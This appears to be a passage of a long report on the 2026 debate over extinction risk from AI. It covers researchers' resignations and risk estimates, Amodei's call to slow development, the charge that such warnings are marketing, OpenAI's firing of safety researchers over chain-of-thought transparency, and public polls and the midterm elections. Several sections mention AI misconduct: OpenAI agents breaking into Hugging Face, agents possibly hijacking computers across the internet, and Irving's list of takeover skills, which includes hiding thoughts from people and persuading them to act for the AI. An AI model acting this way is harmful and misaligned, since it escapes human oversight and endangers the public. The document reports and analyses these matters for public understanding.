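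OpenAI supported both letters. They are compatible in principle, because one concerns who may use a model and the other concerns how fast companies develop new ones. But good open models would make a slowdown harder to arrange, since more groups could use them to automate research.

Economists were concerned about the speed of economic change. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement of 13 July organised by Erik Brynjolfsson and three colleagues. The signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates, warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in much less time. They wanted institutions that would steer AI towards complementing human workers. The number of signatories grew from just over 200 to nearly 2,000 within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

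Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, said that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but might have only a few years to adapt to AI, according to CMS's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor expect almost the opposite. The economists' warning does not depend on misalignment, because even perfectly obedient AI can replace workers. Jack Clark of Anthropic signed both the economists' statement and the employees' letter.

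Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a watchdog. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) describes it as a standards body that would develop tests for dangerous abilities and apply them to new models before general release. The body would be international, according to CNN, and Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea. But a check before release might not have prevented the July breach, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models internally. The body would also need rules for internal testing, like those SB 1047 would have imposed in California.

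Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, saw concentrated control of AI as the greater danger. On the day his chief scientist signed "Pacing the Frontier", he complained that rival laboratories' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". The Next Web also quotes him as telling The New York Times that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values". Lazar and colleagues had also called the people who control AI the greater danger in 2023, but they were referring to executives such as Zuckerberg. Giving more people access to powerful models would weaken a few companies' control of AI, but it would do little to prevent accidents. It might even cause more of them, since every new operator could make the mistake that Meta disclosed the following week.

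## The resignation of September 2026 and the charge that warnings are marketing

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had helped train models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He insisted this was not a marketing stunt. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and critics had been saying since 2023 that AI companies talked about extinction because it was good for business.

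### The resignation and the reply

Coxon's complaint was more specific than most of the headlines. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure of competition, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also thought private companies should not make such decisions alone. He believed that many people at OpenAI had not understood what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had but carried on because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

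Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead but feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He was hopeful about agreements between American laboratories and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes him adding that he thought the risk from present models was low, but was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders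 Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that Coxon likewise told CNN that current models could damage infrastructure but were not intelligent enough to cause extinction.

Both men were therefore talking about systems that nobody had built, and their dates depend on how soon AI can automate AI research.

### Why a familiar figure shocked people

Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Others had said much the same to far smaller audiences. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares the post with Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026, which drew about a million in two days.

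Hubinger's figure wasn't new either, since surveys of AI researchers had produced similar ones for years. Axios suggests that people inside and outside the laboratories understand such figures differently. Among researchers, 10 percent can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented, but almost nobody would accept a 10 percent risk of catastrophe from a drug or a nuclear reactor. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still did not know how to make it safe.

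This comparison is fair to Hubinger because it concerns the next aircraft, not the one on the runway. It also shows why his job mattered, since he was one of the people responsible for preventing the disaster he warned about. But engineers can count how often aircraft crash, and nobody can check Hubinger's figure that way. On the other hand, passengers can refuse to board an aircraft, a choice people don't have with the risks of AI.

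Lichtenberg thinks the timing also helped. By early 2026 most Americans opposed new data centres, so Coxon was warning people who already disliked the AI industry. Lichtenberg also mentions "availability cascades", a term the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use for beliefs that seem more plausible the more often people hear them. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so we can't judge from the number of views whether Coxon was right.

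### A coin flip

Geoffrey Irving gave a much higher figure in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, published in TIME on 3 October (Irving, 2026). He is a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute and had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. He believes there is about a 50 percent chance that everyone dies because of AI smarter than people, and he wants a pause now. He does not claim that the figure is precise. He argues that several basic disputes about AI remain open, and he expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course.

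According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of the essay, Irving thinks a superintelligence would need only four skills to kill everyone:

- hacking, so that it could move between computer systems
- persuasion, so that people would act for it
- hiding its thoughts from people
- planning and coordination among many copies or agents.

He argues that these are very close to the skills companies deliberately train for.

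Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technology at RAND, calls such forecasts "prophecies" because each rests on assumptions nobody can test. The Los Angeles Times reports that he and his colleagues examined nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate as routes to extinction. They could not rule out extinction, but thought each route required human action and would be very hard to complete. Irving's second skill partly answers this, since a persuasive machine could get people to act for it. But open disputes don't by themselves make the odds even, and someone equally unsure about all of them could reasonably put the odds at 5 percent.

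The estimates people cited that autumn cover different events and periods:

| Person | Position | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Former chief scientist, UK AI Security Institute | About 50% | Everyone dies because of AI smarter than people |
| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google in 2023 | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction |
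| Elon Musk | Head of SpaceX, which owns xAI | Up to 20% | AI causes human extinction |
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Mikita Balesni | OpenAI, until October 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans |
| Jensen Huang | Head of Nvidia | 0% | The world ends in 2030 |

### Amodei proposes a slower pace

Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares doing safety research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

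He had changed his mind because AI had been speeding up AI research considerably since about the summer, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This would fall far short of extinction, but unlike most of the forecasts in the table, it can be checked by September 2027.

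His plan has three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
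3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

In their July letter, the employees had asked only for the means to slow down. Amodei wrote that companies must actually slow down, although he did not want them to stop training models. Musk replied "Dario is right", and Sam Altman agreed and promised outside evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reports that Demis Hassabis also supported the general direction but said the details needed work. President Trump rejected a slowdown.

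Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan. Amazon did not support an industry-wide slowdown at all.

### The charge of self-interest, from 2023 to 2026

The best-known version of the charge in 2023 concerned regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. That October, Andrew Ng told The Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. Deborah Raji made a similar objection to licences that year. Hinton did not fit this theory well, since he had quit his job at Google to talk about the danger.

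By 2026 critics could point to a second motive. Axios reported that Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, and that many people read Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or "fear marketing". On the marketing view, a company that says its next product might end the world is also saying it will be extraordinarily powerful, which investors may like to hear. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes people who read Amodei's essay as a ploy ahead of the sale, though he chose to take Amodei at his word.

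Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and says the AI industry has imposed the extinction story. This is historically wrong, because Omohundro and Bostrom had published the main arguments before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, though the companies may well have helped to spread the story.

Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips that train most large models, called AI leaders irresponsible for scaring the public, according to Hong (2026) in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’* reports that Huang thought companies calling for a slowdown were asking for relief from existing laws and, in some cases, protection from liability for harm their products might cause.

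If talk of extinction is a sales pitch, it should come mainly from people with something to sell, make their company look good, and fade when it starts to hurt the business. If companies want regulatory capture, they should favour rules that hurt their competitors more than themselves.

### What did the speakers stand to gain?

The charge that warnings are marketing fits Coxon badly. He left Anthropic after four months, and employees have to stay six months before they own any of their shares, so he gave his up. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic.

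However, he still had equity in OpenAI, which could benefit him if the warnings made all AI companies look more valuable. This would be an odd way to promote OpenAI, since he had accused it of behaving irresponsibly and suggested a ban on improving its models. He may have wanted attention or influence, but that is a different motive from selling shares.

Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, so the suspicion of marketing is more reasonable in his case. But a company that sells itself as the careful one gains little when its own head of alignment science says it has no plan for the hardest part of his job. His qualification that today's product is safe and tomorrow's will be immensely powerful is more ambiguous, because it would suit a salesman but also someone who sincerely believed the argument about recursive self-improvement.

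The leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share sale doesn't settle the matter either. According to the Los Angeles Times, the company warned in it that its work could pose "existential risks to humanity". Companies list dangers in such documents partly so that investors cannot sue them later for hiding something. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes the optimistic part of the pitch as a potential market of $30 trillion.

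Investors' reactions would be a more direct test, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares that September. Huamani (2026) reported that both were still preparing to go public. Without a share price, nobody can easily tell whether the warnings made the companies more or less valuable.

The clearest evidence against the charge that warnings are marketing comes from people outside the industry. In the summer of 2026 Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. He was very worried about extinction and saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. He then founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute.

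In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Timothy Gowers (2026), also a mathematician, explains why he joined the advisory panel although he was less worried than Tsimerman. He had always been more anxious about climate change and did not know how much he ought to worry about AI, but the stakes were so high that he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about it. If mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by even 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation (0.001 × about 8 billion).

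Tsimerman, Gowers, Hinton and Bengio do not sell AI models, although Tsimerman now has an institute to run, and academics can pick up fears from the news like anyone else. A theory about share prices can explain how and when some executives talk about extinction, but not why so many other people do.

### What rules did the companies want?

The suspicion about regulation has better support, though less so in its original form. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a leaked draft of a federal law that Anthropic had been circulating privately. Under the draft, the government could halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to one court in Washington. The government would have to prove that the risk was imminent and that no milder measure would work. Any order would expire after 45 days. The draft would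 also stop states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents, which would undo most of the main laws in California, New York and Illinois.

Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wants much stricter oversight, so he is not a neutral reader. But if he describes the draft correctly, it fits the broader worry that companies want to write their own rules, though not Ng's theory, because a law that makes models hard to stop would do little to hinder start-ups.

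It also fits poorly with the company's warnings. Wiblin thinks it is unclear whether a credible 10 percent chance of extinction within a year would be enough to get an order. Anthropic might reply that a government could abuse an easier power against companies it disliked. Still, one would expect people who share Hubinger's fears to want an effective power to restrain AI companies.

TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* finds a similar contradiction across the industry. It reports that Anthropic refused to let Britain's AI Security Institute test the Mythos 5.1 model before release. Altman, Musk, Huang and Mark Zuckerberg had also recently attended a G20 technology ministers' meeting where the American government promoted light regulation.

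Huang's own suspicion has some basis in Amodei's essay, which says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. But the essay does not request protection from lawsuits over harm, which is different from permission to coordinate.

The companies have agreed to give outside evaluators some access, though less than they promised. Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access to its offices, tools and systems, but not to the designs of its models. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but says the terms fall short of the access Altman had promised. One of the groups, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask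 Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

### Motive and truth

AI might be dangerous even if every executive who warned of extinction did so for money. Someone who sells flood insurance has a motive to warn about the river whether or not it is rising.

A speaker's motive matters if we have only their word for a claim. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, so it is reasonable to give it less weight because of where he works. The same applies to Huang's figure of zero, since Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if companies slowed down. His figure is also about 2030, while Hubinger's covers a decade. In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026), Huang objects that such predictions are not based on science, but this objection applies equally to his own.

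Other evidence depends much less on anyone's honesty about their beliefs. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion before OpenAI had explained it, and outside investigators later examined the records. The detection and the records are evidence about whether companies can control their models, regardless of who profits from the answer.

Self-interest matters most when deciding who should be in charge. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race, and objects to letting the industry police itself. Amodei says developers would lose no commercial advantage under coordinated pacing, which would appeal to the company in front. His competitors endorsed pacing too, so they presumably did not see it only as a trap, though they gave up little by endorsing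 it. Karpf's objection is stronger if the danger is real, because a conflict of interest matters more when more is at stake.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

The public can better judge the companies' warnings if employees are free to explain the reasons for them. On 1 October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times.

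The dispute began with the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. Researchers read this "chain of thought" to find out what a model is doing, and OpenAI's staff had used it to investigate the July breach. In August Balesni and others proposed that companies agree not to adopt designs that hide it. He discussed the proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and says that OpenAI had authorised this and that he had removed company secrets. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which was investigating the breach with Greenblatt's help.

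On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused". The company opened an investigation into the leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal.

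OpenAI says the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company says that its investigation found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers have described, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It has not said publicly what the further breach was. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

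The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information. In posts quoted by The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself.

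Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company has good reasons to protect its designs and may have legal reasons to keep quiet about former employees. But The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI also fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak, which he disputed. Because of that history, some former staff are unwilling to trust an explanation without details.

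In OpenAI's favour, all three had criticised the industry openly while they worked there. Mowshowitz collected some of their posts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Balesni had written that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

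The dispute was about contact with outsiders concerning particular systems. A general warning of extinction does a company little harm and may even impress investors, but details of a design that makes a model harder to monitor could help competitors and alarm regulators. If employees can safely give a probability of doom but not the technical reasons for it, the public will hear more figures that it cannot check.

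In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three asked the company to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, to keep its models' reasoning readable, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives later asked Altman to protect whistleblowers. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. If so, silence from the rest of OpenAI's staff is poor evidence that they are not worried.

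## How voters and governments responded in autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation and his former employers' calls for a slowdown drew public attention to the risk of human extinction from AI in September 2026. Pollsters in several countries soon found that many people were worried and wanted AI development to slow down. In the US congressional elections two months later, hardly any voters named AI as the main reason for their vote.

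These results are compatible, because salience, meaning how high people rank an issue among their concerns, is different from whether they think it serious.

### A poll in six countries

The London firm Public First ran the largest of these polls for Politico on 13–15 September. IRTAFAX (2026), a Ukrainian-language site, reports that the firm surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain), with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Depending on the country, 45.1 to 50.8 percent wanted to pause development of more powerful AI, and 30.6 to 39.8 percent wanted it to continue. Between 55 and 65 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, while 22 to 33 percent thought the risk very low or nonexistent.

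TheBlaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that, of 2,064 American adults, 17 percent said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Headlines gave the combined total, as in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. But the largest group in that 63 percent chose the mildest of the three answers, and "moderate" may mean a 1 percent chance to one person and 30 percent to another.

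The 17 percent are harder to understand. People who really expected AI to destroy humanity would presumably care about little else, but few Americans voted that way in November. Some may have chosen the answer to express general alarm, and others may feel helpless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, mentioned the film *Terminator* but was most worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), he says he can do nothing to control AI.

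The pause question also combined two ideas. According to *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, choosing a pause meant agreeing both that AI was already "good enough" and that companies should stop improving it to reduce the risks. The other option was to continue because more advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Someone who thought AI was frightening but nowhere near good enough had no obvious answer.

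Americans who voted for Donald Trump and Kamala Harris in 2024 differed more over what to do than over the danger. Trump's voters favoured a pause by 44 to 40 percent and Harris's by 58 to 28 percent, although 17 percent of each group thought destruction almost certain. Nearly half of Trump's voters said the United States should not let other countries overtake it, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. In Canada and Britain, 53 percent preferred to put safety first even if that meant falling behind, as Dima (2026) reports in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie*.

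In all six countries, more people thought AI employees sincerely believed their warnings than thought they were promoting their products. In the United States, about half thought the employees were sincere, while 26 percent called the warnings a marketing strategy.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours new technology, told Politico that the results were a classic "techno-panic". He pointed out that in every country except Spain at least a third of people rarely or never used AI, so they had heard frightening stories without feeling the benefits. If he is right, people who use AI more should worry less. American polls suggest otherwise, at least when age groups are compared. Voters under 30 are three times as likely as those over 65 to use AI every month, yet 70 percent of adults under 30 say it is developing too fast, compared with 60 percent of those over 60. This doesn't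 refute Chilson, because young people also have longer careers to lose, but lack of experience with AI cannot be the whole explanation.

In two 2026 polls, Americans worried more about misuse of AI than about AI acting on its own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a poll of 2,051 American adults on 16–18 September. Most worried that AI models would harm people on their own initiative, but even more worried about people using AI to do harm. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked respondents to choose, and 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous agents. AI researchers have also tended to rank misuse first.

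### How wording changes the answer

Americans wanted AI to slow down long before Coxon resigned. In a 2023 poll commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution, nine times as many voters wanted to slow AI down as to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach and rapid progress, according to its *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

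Several more polls followed in September 2026. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked about a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, according to Common Dreams. Reuters and Ipsos asked whether a slowdown would be good or bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The AP-NORC Center (2026), a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute in Chicago, asked about the current speed.

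| American poll | People | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | 1,001 | Slow down or speed up | 72% and 8% |
| Fox News, 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful development, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 and 2 in 10 |
| Data for Progress, published 9 September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence | 68% and 25% |
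| Politico, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | Pause because AI is good enough, or continue for its benefits | 48% and 31% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 September | 1,277 adults | A slowdown would be good or bad | 55% and 13% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64%, 27% and 8% |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Adults nationwide | Four options, including stopping until safety can be evaluated, and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |

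In September polls, 48 percent of Americans surveyed by Politico and 77 percent of those surveyed by Quinnipiac wanted AI development to go slower than its present pace. Quinnipiac's figure combines people who wanted AI companies to slow down with the 30 percent who wanted them to stop. Politico didn't offer a milder option, so some of its 48 percent might have preferred a slowdown.

More people will endorse safety as a principle than will endorse a particular way of achieving it. The Fox question gave respondents little room to express doubt, and few people will tell an interviewer that they oppose being careful. When Reuters and Ipsos asked about a slowdown, nearly a third of people were unsure or did not answer. In the same survey, 73 percent preferred safe and responsible development, while 23 percent preferred staying ahead of the rest of the world.

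The Data for Progress question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so people who wanted only one had to judge both together. Sixty-three percent of Republicans and 72 percent of Democrats supported the combined proposal. The firm published its results the day after Coxon resigned, so his post probably influenced few of the answers.

Sponsors can also choose which results to emphasise. Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for regulation, lists an October 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute in which 64 percent wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe. The institute had announced the same share for the narrower idea of delaying only superintelligence. In the same poll, 57 percent rejected "expert-level AI" under present conditions, but only 17 percent wanted it never to be developed. Still, Quinnipiac and AP-NORC, which were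 not campaigning for a pause, also found clear majorities uneasy about the pace of AI development.

Secondhand reports can also misstate poll results. About half of the AP-NORC respondents thought it highly important for the government to promote technological innovation. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) instead reported that half thought the government's support for AI was about innovation.

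The September warnings may have changed what people paid attention to more than what they believed. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. But the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose only from 36 percent in August to 39 percent, which could be chance. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March.

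### Extinction against jobs and bills

About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Respondents could rate every aim as important, so the poll doesn't show which of the two they would put first.

AI looks less pressing when compared with other worries. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) describes a survey of 5,062 American adults conducted from 28 September to 4 October. The table shows the share who were very concerned about each subject.

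| Economic concern | Very concerned |
|---|---|
| Price of petrol and energy | 74% |
| Price of food and consumer goods | 73% |
| Cost of healthcare | 69% |
| Cost of housing | 66% |
| AI's role in the economy | 50% |
| People unable to find work | 48% |
| The stock market | 21% |

Half the country is very concerned, which is a large share for a subject that few people discussed four years earlier. Concern about household bills is still much more common, and Pew asked about the economy, not human survival. Fear for one's own job is less common but growing. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 percent of workers worried technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year before. The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran came first when Gallup asked voters in October what mattered most to them, according to *The Issues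 Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*.

None of these surveys asked people to choose directly between extinction and power bills as concerns. The closest evidence comes from the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press governments for stronger rules on AI. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested which of 18 messages would make 1,063 Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a politician. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

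They used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling. Each message came up about three times per person. This method prevents people from calling everything important, which they could do when rating harms in most of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most groups, though they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to a danger with no precedent in their own lives. They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI.

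The method ranks messages, so a message can come last and still persuade many people. One badly chosen message can also skew a theme's average. Mental health, for example, did poorly largely because people disliked a line about AI being a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Picking a message on a screen is also much easier than writing to a politician. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the problem with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

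Two of the four researchers work for the foundation, and the others work for the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They had already concluded from earlier surveys that jobs and relationships were good subjects for a campaign, and the test supported that plan. They still consider extinction a real danger, and hope that rules people demand for everyday reasons, such as independent audits and testing before release, will later help protect against catastrophe too.

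The conclusion that extinction doesn't engage people looks less certain now that Coxon's post has drawn such a large audience. But viewing a post is different from signing a petition, and repeating the test now would show whether the autumn's news has changed the ranking.

### What the midterm elections showed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) attributes the result mainly to inflation, government corruption and dislike of the president, based on a survey of voters in all 50 states. In the exit polls summarised by CBS News (2026), voters asked to pick their most important issue most often chose the economy, followed by the state of democracy.

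AI entered the campaign mainly through data centres, the buildings that house the computers used to train and run AI models. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that opponents of development won 40 of 41 local contests over data centres. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement.

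Other figures seem to contradict this apparently overwhelming verdict. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent. In an October NBC News poll, 3 percent thought AI data centres were the country's most important issue. Yet according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), a majority told exit pollsters that data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote.

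Most of the difference comes from what people were asked. Cygnal's and NBC's figures count only the issue each person put first. In the exit polls, people could call any number of issues major, and roughly nine in ten said this of corruption and of the cost of living. Data centres were well behind both. In the local votes, people were asked whether they wanted data centres in their own area. Such questions tend to reach the ballot where somebody plans to build one or residents fear it, so the 41 places were not representative of the country.

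Whether the issue helped Democrats is less clear. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) thinks anger over data centres contributed to Democratic victories, and notes that well-funded groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn spending into wins. In *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), researchers report on a national survey of 1,000 adults in August. People who opposed local data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and background. This is consistent with the issue winning votes, but people may also have adopted the view of a party they already preferred.

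However, Democrats who featured data centres prominently in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason argues that Democrats couldn't gain much by attacking data centres because Republicans had turned against them too. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) partly supports this, since most Republican voters opposed having a data centre nearby and still voted Republican.

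An exit poll sponsored by Climate Power, a campaign group, was much more favourable to Democrats than the AP-NORC poll. Hart Research asked voters in battleground areas about AI data centres, and Climate Power announced a 21-point Democratic advantage, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). In the AP-NORC poll, only 23 percent of Americans trusted Democrats more on AI, while 21 percent trusted Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. The two polls covered different people and asked about different things, so both may be accurate. But Democrats who relied only on the exit poll would greatly overestimate how much the public trusts them to handle AI.

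People who opposed data centres weren't mostly afraid of extinction either. In the August survey, 65 percent opposed having one in their community. When researchers asked these opponents to explain why in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life, 13 percent distrust of AI or its makers, and 10 percent higher utility bills. Reason, by contrast, calls electricity prices the main worry about data centres. Perhaps people think of water and noise first, but readily agree about bills when somebody mentions them.

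Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats fear of extinction and opposition to data centres as separate sources of hostility to AI. That seems right for most voters, though a politician can combine the two. William Lawrence, the Democratic nominee for a House seat in Michigan, wanted to pause both AI models and data centres. He said even a 5 percent chance of an AI-made bioweapon, an entrenched authoritarian government or a hacker AI wrecking the economy was too great.

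Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, heard a vaguer complaint. He told Newsweek that voters felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, but were not angry about any one thing AI was doing. That feeling could support almost any policy, from retraining workers to banning superintelligence, so it gives a new Congress little guidance.

### Washington between a ban and a hoax

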